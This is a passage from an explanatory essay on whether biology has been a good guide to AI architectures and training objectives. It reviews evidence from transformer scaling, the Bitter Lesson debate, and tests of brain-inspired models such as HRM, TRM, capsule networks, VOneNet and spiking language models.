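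Extending the measured trends to the amount of computation that a notable model typically used in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

On this estimate, one architectural change mattered more than everything else. The "other changes" include the activation functions and forms of normalisation that came after 2017.

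The figure of 352 could be far off, because it is extrapolated a very long way from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The first two rows still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way. Engineers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have done little of this for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The team also ran no experiments on datasets, the part of training most likely to rival architecture as a source of gains.

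Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did test datasets. They combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same period and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data raised scores by 12.0 and newer models by 3.7. "Models" here includes optimisers and step-size schedules, which belong to the training method, so architecture alone contributed even less.

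This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han's oldest model, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Architecture may have mattered most around 2017 and data most afterwards. Patel and Han also warn that their result doesn't prove that work on models was unimportant. Much of that work let engineers train larger networks without breakdowns, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large networks, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

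Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats both explanations as open, and adds that relaxing the assumptions behind estimates of software progress can change them by nearly a factor of ten. In late 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Neither estimate covers this faster fall, and its speed doesn't show whether architecture, data or computing power caused it.

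So it isn't true in general that architecture matters less than training. The claim roughly holds for image recognition since about 2015 and language models since about 2019, when engineers already had architectures that trained well, but not for the move to the transformer. That move also shows that architecture can matter without biology being a useful guide to it. The transformer was the most valuable architectural change in recent AI, but it didn't come from neuroscience, and it removed recurrence, a feature that networks had shared with brains.

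### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is the best-known argument for putting less knowledge into the design of AI systems. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their knowledge of the problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of people who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton recommended search and learning because both keep improving as computers get faster.

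Sutton was mainly criticising the practice of building in knowledge about particular subjects, such as chess strategy or the way the throat produces speech. His criticism might not apply to a general principle of learning taken from the brain. But he also wrote that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, which is an argument against copying detailed circuits and equally against writing dozens of special objectives for a network because the brain appears to have them.

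The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that convolutional networks, one of the main successes of learning, work because people designed them to handle objects that change position. In his view, researchers had moved their ingenuity from designing features to designing the network's layout and the dataset. He added that children don't need enormous datasets, so something must be missing. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, similarly argued that built-in assumptions are most useful when data is scarce. Go has a perfect simulator that can supply unlimited practice, but a self-driving car will always meet rare situations with little or no data.

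Gundlach's results support both sides. Most of the gains came from more computation, as Sutton would expect, but the transformer's predictions improved faster with extra computation than the LSTM's did, so people still had to design an architecture that could make use of it. The transformer also fits Sutton's lesson because it assumes less about its input than convolution or recurrence does.

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clean example. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they use a lot of computation but also a lot of human knowledge, in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On this view, the most useful thing to take from animals is how they learn by acting and seeing what happens, and their wiring matters little.

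### Many objectives that change with age

Marblestone and colleagues make the fullest case for looking to biology for objectives. They observed in 2016 that most networks learned by minimising one simple quantity, or "cost function", such as the number of misclassified pictures, across the whole network and throughout training. They proposed that the brain instead has many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up.

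Their argument starts from what a young animal needs to learn. It gets few labelled examples but a huge amount of unlabelled experience, where a general learning method could find endless patterns and miss the few that matter for survival. Evolution could solve this by supplying a sequence of objectives, each preparing the animal for the next.

They suggested how this might work for faces. A simple inborn detector could pick out probable faces by responding to two dots above a line. Its signal could train a more capable brain area to recognise real faces. Later, signals from brain areas involved in social rewards could train that area to tell expressions apart. A duckling similarly learns what its parent looks like soon after hatching, then uses this memory to set itself goals, such as staying close.

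Marblestone has since put more weight on this part of the theory. In December 2025 he told Patel that the field had neglected the role of specific objectives. Engineers like mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next word, while evolution may have built a lot of detail into the brain's objectives. He drew on the researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that steers it with inborn reactions. The steering part might react to anything that scuttles like a spider. The learning part learns to predict that reaction, and can then produce fear when someone merely says there is a spider on your back.

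He also cited atlases of the mouse brain, published in 2023, that found more varied types of neuron in deep regions such as the hypothalamus than in the cortex, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its special-purpose design into the steering system. But those regions also control temperature, hunger and much else that needs special circuits, so the variety is only weak evidence about objectives.

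Marblestone and colleagues gave wiring a role in learning. Their third hypothesis was that learning takes place within a structure suited to the animal's problems, including areas specialised for memory, routing information and choosing actions. They also wrote that insights into the mathematics of optimisation, rather than findings about the brain, had guided many of machine learning's major developments.

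### What happens when engineers borrow objectives

Curiosity is a useful test because psychologists have long noticed that children and animals explore without any outside reward. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave a program a reward for being surprised:

reward = (what happened − what the program predicted)²

Both terms describe the next situation as a list of features. If a door opens onto a room that the program has seen many times, its prediction is nearly right, so it gets almost no reward. It gets more for a new room. The program learned to make progress in *Super Mario Bros.* with no other reward.

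But in 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television that showed random pictures into a maze, and the program explored much more slowly. Random pictures are always surprising, so the program kept getting rewarded for watching them, whereas children lose interest in static. Psychology had suggested a useful objective, but the working formula was too simple, and nobody knew enough about the brain to find the right one there.

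Attempts to copy a child's experience have been less successful. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the early teens. Many teams ordered the text to imitate a child's development, but most gained little. The best entries used a modified transformer called LTG-BERT, so a change of architecture did better than a developmental curriculum.

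Current language models learn from a sequence of objectives. They first predict text, then learn to give answers that people prefer, and often train on problems that a program can check. This only loosely resembles the idea that objectives change during development. Engineers added each stage to fix a practical problem, and each stage applies to the whole network, whereas Marblestone proposed separate objectives for separate areas. No one has yet shown at large scale that dozens of brain-like objectives work better than a few simple ones.

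### Zador's case for innate wiring

Anthony Zador argued for nearly the opposite priority in "A critique of pure learning" (2019). He wrote that animals learn too fast, and know too much at birth, for clever learning to be the main source of their abilities. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Zador concluded that evolution had produced most of these abilities and stored them in the genome as instructions for wiring a brain.

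The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or 6 billion bits in total. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so naming the target of one synapse takes about 37 bits. Doing this for 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could easily specify them all.

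A human genome must therefore contain general rules, such as one that connects each cell of a certain type to its nearest neighbours of another type. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He thought it might be useful, because rules short enough to fit in a genome have to be general. He suggested that engineers optimise the wiring of their networks, as evolution does with brains.

*Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the part of the fly's brain that processes vision as about as close to a literal convolutional network as biology could be expected to produce. It consists of repeated columns in a hexagonal grid, and the cells of each type act like one feature map. Flies raised in darkness develop almost normal visual behaviour, so experience seems to contribute little to the connections, though spontaneous activity before the fly emerges may still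 play a part. The fly grows the same circuit many times, which is one way a brain could come close to sharing weights without copying synapses.

The map of the fly's neurons supports Zador's claim about brains, but it came too late to guide engineers, who had been using convolution for decades. The map itself depended on convolutional networks that engineers had built to trace the neurons in microscope images.

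It is also unclear whether innate wiring corresponds to architecture. An artificial network's layout is separate from its weights, whereas an animal's genome influences both which cells connect and how strongly. A newborn colt is more like a mostly trained network than an empty layout, and its evolution is more like the training. Zador made this point himself when he described evolution and learning as two nested optimisation processes. Engineers already give new systems a head start by beginning with a trained network, without using a genome.

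Zador and Marblestone disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both think the genome provides something specific that current AI lacks, but they differ over whether it mostly specifies what the animal does or what it learns. The two roles can overlap. For example, a detector for two dots above a line is innate wiring that also supplies an objective for the rest of the brain.

### Why brain wiring may not suit computers

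The brain's wiring solves the brain's problems, which differ from a computer's. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks themselves lost out for decades because they didn't suit the available hardware. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another team did similar work with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips, a technology developed for video games.

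Graphics chips are fast at multiplying large, regular grids of numbers, but a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. If a layer has a million possible connections and 95% of them are missing, it needs only 50,000 multiplications. A graphics chip may still finish sooner by doing all million than by looking up which ones to skip. A sparse, brain-like layout can therefore run slower than a dense one on a graphics chip, even when it would run faster on other hardware.

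Smith's comparison of image networks is a small example of this. The convolutional network was the most efficient of the four on the newer chip, which its designers had optimised it for, but two of the transformers were more efficient on the older chip. The networks were the same on both chips, so a researcher with different equipment would have drawn a different conclusion about architecture.

Hooker's argument weakens the evidence against using the brain as a guide. If brain-like designs fail on graphics chips, the chips may be the reason. But anyone building a working system this year must use existing hardware, so the advice to copy the brain's wiring is still poor.

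Brains also have to save energy and space. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for only about 1% of its neurons to be strongly active at once. Glorot and colleagues treated sparse activity as a point in favour of rectifiers, but in brains it might mainly be a way to save energy. Similarly, brains may rely on short connections because long ones take up more space. In a computer, a connection between distant parts of a network may need no more resources than one between neighbours, and the transformer makes full use of this.

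Some of the brain's layout is probably left over from earlier animals, because evolution has to modify what already works and can't start again. In the human eye, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the receptors, and the optic nerve leaves through a hole that creates a blind spot. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has its receptors at the front and no blind spot. Nobody would build a camera laid out like a human eye, but this is obvious only because people understand what an eye is for, and most brain circuits are much harder to judge.

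That ignorance is the most serious obstacle. Biologists published an almost complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still can't use it to predict everything the worm will do. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not always how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the surrounding fluid change its effect. An engineer who copies a circuit therefore has to guess which details to keep, and if the copy fails, the engineer can't tell whether the principle was wrong or a necessary detail was missing.

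### Does the case for objectives hold up?

Objectives avoid some of these difficulties. A reward for surprise works equally well on neurons and graphics chips, and it can be written in one line. Psychologists can also learn about objectives by watching behaviour, without knowing how the brain is wired, as Thorndike did when he studied which responses animals repeat. Training by trial, error and reward reached AI this way, and companies still use it on their best language models.

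Other difficulties apply to objectives as well. Evolution selected the brain's rewards for survival and reproduction, and some of them, such as the taste for as much sugar as possible, suit a world that no longer exists. Scientists also know less about the brain's objectives than about its wiring, because they can photograph a synapse but can only infer a brain area's objective. Marblestone and colleagues offered their account as hypotheses to test.

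History doesn't clearly show that biology is a better guide to training, either. The field's clearest direct borrowing from neuroscience, Fukushima's alternation of simple and complex cells, is a matter of architecture. Learning rules modelled on the synapse have matched backpropagation only on modest tasks, and curricula, which order training examples from easy to hard, have helped less than hoped. If "training" means everything that sets the weights, biology has been a poor guide to most of it.

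A narrower version of the second claim is defensible. At least since the neocognitron, studies of how animals and people behave have been a better guide to what a system should learn from than studies of the brain have been to how it should be wired. This is true even though architecture can matter as much as training, as the transformer showed. The judgement applies only to the past and rests heavily on one success, reinforcement learning. Marblestone's prediction that richer objectives would improve AI is a reasonable extension of it, but still needs a large experiment in which such objectives outperform simpler ones.

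## What happens when new architectures are modelled on the brain and then tested?

Researchers still design networks around ideas from the brain, and when they publish their code, others can remove the biological part and see what changes. Most of the recent designs tested this way did worse than a simpler design or only matched it. The gains that held up are narrower. Noise protects image recognisers against tampering, sparse activity saves energy on specialised chips, and a mixture of fast and slow units helps small networks learn from few examples.

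### A fast module and a slow one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has had the most thorough testing. Researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, and Tsinghua University built it to solve puzzles that take many steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew on the cortex, where higher areas combine information over longer periods than lower ones. It also cited brain rhythms of different speeds and the feedback connections that let areas refine their activity.

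HRM consists of two small transformers, each with a state that it keeps and updates. The fast module, L, updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. Then the slow module, H, updates once:

fast ← L(fast + slow + puzzle), repeated

slow ← H(slow + fast)

In the main experiments, the fast module ran twice for each run of the slow one. The program went through this cycle twice before reading an answer from the slow module's state. It then fed both modules' states back in and started again, up to 16 times. During training, it compared its answer with the correct one after every pass.

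Wang and colleagues also gave biological reasons for their training method. They likened its repeated corrections to brain rhythms that regulate when learning happens. They calculated slopes through only the last update of each module, partly because full backpropagation would require storing and replaying the whole history of activity, which a brain is unlikely to do.

HRM has only 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. It solved 55.0% of very hard sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. On ARC-AGI, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, it scored 40.3% on the first version and 5.0% on the harder second version. The paper's abstract calls the sudoku results nearly perfect and mentions only 1,000 training samples, but the near-perfect score came from a network trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

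Wang and colleagues also checked whether the trained HRM resembled the brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a network's activity varies in. If activity varies equally in only four directions, for example, the ratio is 4. The slow module scored 90.0, about three times the fast module's 30.2, whereas the two had scored about the same before training. Higher areas of the mouse cortex similarly score 2.25 times as high as lower ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was only a correlation, so it doesn't show that HRM works because of the resemblance.

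### What ARC Prize found

After the HRM paper went viral, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tested HRM. It scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI and 2% on those from the second. The foundation's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls the 32% impressive for such a small network but doesn't count the 2% as meaningful progress.

The foundation then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that gap.

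Repeated refinement mattered much more. Letting the network revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. The benefit came mostly from training with refinement. A network trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it had only one pass at test time. Wang and colleagues had connected refinement with feedback in the brain, but ARC Prize points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a refinement loop and learned when to stop.

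The training data also mattered. To solve a puzzle, HRM receives a code identifying it, not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that code. It can't be used on puzzles whose codes weren't in its training data. When the foundation removed 560 other puzzles from the training data and kept only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, HRM still scored 31%, compared with 41% before. Most of its ability came from training on the test puzzles' examples, which makes it less surprising that it outscored general-purpose language models.

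### The same idea without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal built a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) complained that HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts helped and why. The paper redescribes the slow state as a draft of the answer and the fast state as working notes. In TRM, one two-layer network updates both.

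| Test | HRM, 27 million parameters | TRM, 5–7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hard sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed TRM's parts one at a time and measured the effect on the sudokus.

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
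| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| Slopes through the last two updates only | 56.5% |

Restoring HRM's shortcut for calculating slopes, which Wang and colleagues had defended as biologically plausible, hurt performance more than any other change. The shortcut is mathematically sound only if the states have stopped changing, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM's had not. Keeping two states did help, but the distinction between a draft and working notes explains why without reference to the cortex. That distinction may also explain the participation ratios, since a state that holds a different answer for every puzzle is likely to vary in many directions.

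ARC Prize gave *Less is More* first place in its 2025 paper awards, but TRM's score depends on more than its architecture. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), solving 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and voting on the answer added 10.75 points, and giving the network the wrong puzzle code reduced its score to zero. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports about the same score as TRM from a small ordinary transformer that also trained on the test puzzles' examples.

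All these scores are far below the current best. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. HRM and TRM are still useful as experiments because they are small enough for others to retrain with one part changed.

### Are two speeds any use?

In 2026, several groups modelled new architectures on the brain and tested them. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) compared one shared module with separate fast and slow modules, using the same total number of parameters. The separate modules did slightly better on sudokus and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, while the shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1.

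Training choices made a far larger difference. In one test, the network had to work out which operations turned a list of numbers into a given result. When the results were larger than any in training, it got 71.2% right with one way of calculating slopes and 17.9% with another, though both passed the slopes back through the same number of updates.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on sudokus. They also tested what each of HRM's modules does by interfering with its state. In sudokus, the slow state held the developing solution. In mazes, the fast state held most of the route. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth pass onwards, while replacing the slow state had little effect until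 the end. HRM therefore doesn't consistently work as a slow planner directing a fast worker.

The best evidence for different speeds comes from a network without two modules. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, used a single state and updated each of its numbers by

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

When *a* is 1, a number copies the latest output, but when *a* is 1/49, the lowest setting for sudokus, it keeps about 54% of its original value after 30 updates. The program reads its answer only from the slower half of the state. The full design scored 91.2% on the sudokus, compared with 81.9% when every number had the same speed and 55.0% without any averaging.

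The range of speeds therefore added about nine points, which supports part of HRM's biological idea. Glass and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting, because an answer that changes slowly can't fit every quirk of 1,000 training puzzles. They also cite recurrent networks from 2007 and 2014 whose units already ran at different speeds, so a designer could have taken the idea from those networks as easily as from the cortex.

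### From puzzles to language

In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence launched HRM-Text, a language model with the same two-speed design. The company advertised it as needing a thousandth of the training text that leading models require (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, reported that it used 100 to 900 times less. The highest figure compares the 36 trillion words and word fragments used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models with the 40 billion different ones used for HRM-Text. HRM-Text was trained on some of its text more than once, and counting those repeats lowers the figure to 600 times. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed for the larger models that wrote part of HRM-Text's training text.

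HRM-Text learned only from questions and answers, not from ordinary web pages. To test the effect of this choice, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer and an HRM network in three ways with equal computation. The scores below are for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the question and the answer | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predict only the answer | 47.7% | 50.6% |
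| Also let all words in the question attend to one another | 53.2% | 60.7% |

The new objective added about seven points to either network. The hierarchy added about three points in the first two rows and more than seven in the last. A transformer with three times as many parameters and about the same total computation scored 56.7%, which reduces HRM's advantage to four points. That advantage is still a real gain for a brain-inspired design, but the objective and the attention pattern didn't come from neuroscience.

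It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the two speeds rather than from repetition. On DROP, a reading test, a network that repeated some of its layers without separate fast and slow modules scored 79.9, against 82.2 for HRM. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tested fast and slow states that share one set of weights, rather than separate modules like those in HRM-Text. Scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks, fell by more than a point on three others, and were substantially worse in mathematics.

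A Danish group, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), built on the design in *Mimir*, training a somewhat larger version on at least five times as much text. Their improved model averaged 77.8 on English tests, compared with 66.1 for HRM-Text. Both models use the same basic architecture, so most of the improvement probably came from data and training. The group also found that the trained network kept working with extra or missing runs of the fast module but broke down if the number of slow runs changed. This shows that the network had come to rely on its slow module, but it doesn't show that the network needed one to begin with.

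### Capsule networks

Capsule networks were an earlier attempt to improve on convolution. Hinton had long objected to pooling because it throws away the positions of features. He proposed small groups of units called capsules, which he compared to the tiny columns of neurons in the cortex. A capsule's activity describes a feature's position and angle as well as whether it is present.

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton made the idea work in 2017 with a procedure called routing. Each capsule predicts the position of any larger object that its feature could belong to. If the capsules for a nose and a mouth both predict a face in the same place, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule. If the mouth is upside down, its capsule's prediction doesn't match the nose capsule's, and the network weakens the mouth capsule's connection to the face capsule.

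Their network misread 0.25% of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network. On digits distorted in ways absent from its training data, it got 79% right, compared with 66% for a convolutional network. But their own ablation tests gave little evidence that routing helped. When they removed an extra objective that made the network redraw each digit, the error rate was 0.34% with one round of routing and 0.35% with three. The design also did poorly on small colour photographs. Seven networks averaged together misclassified 10.6% of them, while the best convolutional networks of the time misclassified fewer than 4%.

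In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that several routing procedures often did worse than giving the connections equal or random strengths. Two years later, Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Han Hu found that capsule networks' resistance to distortion came from other parts of the design. Routing could reduce that resistance, and adding only the helpful parts to convolutional networks made them more robust than capsule networks. Hinton may still be right that vision needs a better way to represent position, but the capsule experiments don't show that his mechanism provides it.

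### An artificial visual cortex at the front

VOneNet is better evidence that biological detail helps. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues published it in 2020 as a way to make image recognisers harder to fool. An attacker who knows a network's weights can make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. People are much less vulnerable to this, so Dapello and colleagues put a model of the primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary convolutional network.

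The front end detects bars and edges with fixed filters, whose sizes and angles match recordings from monkeys. Some of its units imitate simple cells and others complex cells. It also adds noise that grows with the response, as it does in real neurons. A response of 9 typically varies by 3, and a response of 100 by 10. Training changes only the weights in the layers that follow.

| Images | ResNet-50 | With the cortical front end |
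|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| Altered by an attacker | 16.4% | 51.1% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded | 38.8% | 40.0% |

The front end greatly improved performance against attackers, but it lowered performance on ordinary images by almost four points and did little for degraded ones. Dapello and colleagues removed parts of the front end in turn and found that every part contributed, with the noise mattering most against attackers.

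But noise doesn't have to come from a model of the cortex. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter added ordinary random noise to many copies of an image and took the network's most common answer. They proved that no change to the image below a certain size could alter the result. VOneNet shows that a detailed copy of a brain area can be useful, though much of its success comes from its noise.

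### Units with dendrites

The standard artificial neuron leaves out dendrites, and in 2025 Spyridon Chavlis and Yiota Poirazi tested whether adding them would help. In their networks, each dendrite reads a few pixels of an image and passes its output only to its own cell body. A network with 128 cell bodies and eight dendrites on each would need 17,408 weights if every dendrite read 16 of an image's 784 pixels. Two ordinary, fully connected layers with 1,024 and 128 units would need 933,888.

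Chavlis and Poirazi found that dendritic networks matched or beat fully connected ones on small images with far fewer parameters, and overfitted less. This helps when memory or data is scarce. But a dendrite in these networks is an ordinary artificial neuron with few inputs, so the gain comes from leaving out connections. Convolutional networks have done this since the 1980s and also share weights, so a fully connected network is a weak baseline. The approach remains unproven on the large problems for which engineers use transformers.

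### Spikes and the electricity bill

Spiking networks replace the artificial neuron's continuous output with pulses, as in the brain. A unit that doesn't fire sends nothing, so a suitable chip can skip the computation for it. When a unit fires, the chip only has to add a weight, rather than multiply it by the unit's output.

In September 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They started from an existing Qwen transformer, replaced its attention with a kind that needs less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens (words and word fragments). The smaller model kept nearly 90% of the original's performance and started responding to a 4-million-token input more than 100 times faster than the transformer. The speedup came from the change in attention, which doesn't need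 spikes.

The energy claim does depend on spikes. About 69% of possible spikes did not occur, and the researchers estimated that each operation would use 97.7% less energy than standard 16-bit arithmetic. The estimated saving was 85.2% compared with 8-bit arithmetic, which ordinary networks can also use. The researchers calculated these figures for a different kind of chip from the graphics chips they ran the models on, another case of the hardware lottery.

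Critics say such estimates count the energy used for arithmetic but not for memory access. Suppose a multiplication uses 5 units of energy, an addition 1, and fetching a weight from memory 10. An ordinary connection, counted as one multiplication and one fetch, uses 15 units. If a spiking unit fires twice and the chip fetches the weight each time, the connection uses 2 × (1 + 10) = 22 units. Counting only arithmetic, it would use 2 units instead of 5, a saving of 60%. Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong calculated in 2024 that a typical spiking image network would need more than 93% of its possible spikes to be absent before it reliably saved energy. SpikingBrain's figure is 69%, which leaves its saving in doubt, although the threshold may not apply because SpikingBrain is a different kind of network.

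Measurements on special chips are more convincing. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2, a chip modelled on the brain. It produced text up to three times as fast as transformers running on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. The energy saving is useful for battery-powered devices, but it is much smaller than the estimate for SpikingBrain, and the model was tiny by current standards.

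### Companies that bet on the brain

Numenta has been trying to build brain-based architectures the longest. Jeff Hawkins co-founded the company in 2005 to work out how the neocortex operates and build machines on the same principles. Its first method learned sequences with units modelled on cortical neurons. In 2016 its researchers reported that the method predicted demand for New York taxis about as accurately as an LSTM and adapted quickly when the pattern changed, but engineers kept using LSTMs and later moved to transformers.

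Numenta had a clearer success with sparsity. In 2022 Kevin Hunter, Lawrence Spracklen and Subutai Ahmad reported that networks with few connections and few active units ran up to 100 times faster, and with up to 100 times the energy efficiency, on reprogrammable chips. The idea came from the brain, but an engineer trying to save computation could also have reached it. Hawkins's more ambitious theory is that each small column of the cortex builds its own model of an object and the columns then vote. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, tests the theory with software that learned 77 household objects in simulation. The software learns quickly from little data, but recognising simulated objects is far less than leading AI systems can do.

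Flapping Airplanes is a newer company with a looser connection to biology. It launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors and wants to train capable models on far less data. Its founders told TechCrunch that they see the brain as proof that this is possible, but don't intend to copy it closely. The funding shows that investors take the goal seriously, but not that brain-inspired methods will reach it.

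### The failures nobody sees

Published results probably make brain-inspired designs look better than they are, because researchers rarely write up ideas that didn't work. If 20 groups each test a feature of the brain that doesn't improve artificial networks, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will have something to publish. The same bias affects engineering ideas, so comparing published successes can't show which source of ideas is more reliable.

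Unusually, *Less is More* lists Jolicoeur-Martineau's failed experiments so that others need not repeat them. Outside checks are also uneven because they tend to follow publicity. ARC Prize examined HRM after online posts about it had drawn millions of views. If a less publicized model had the same weaknesses, researchers might never have compared it with a simpler one.
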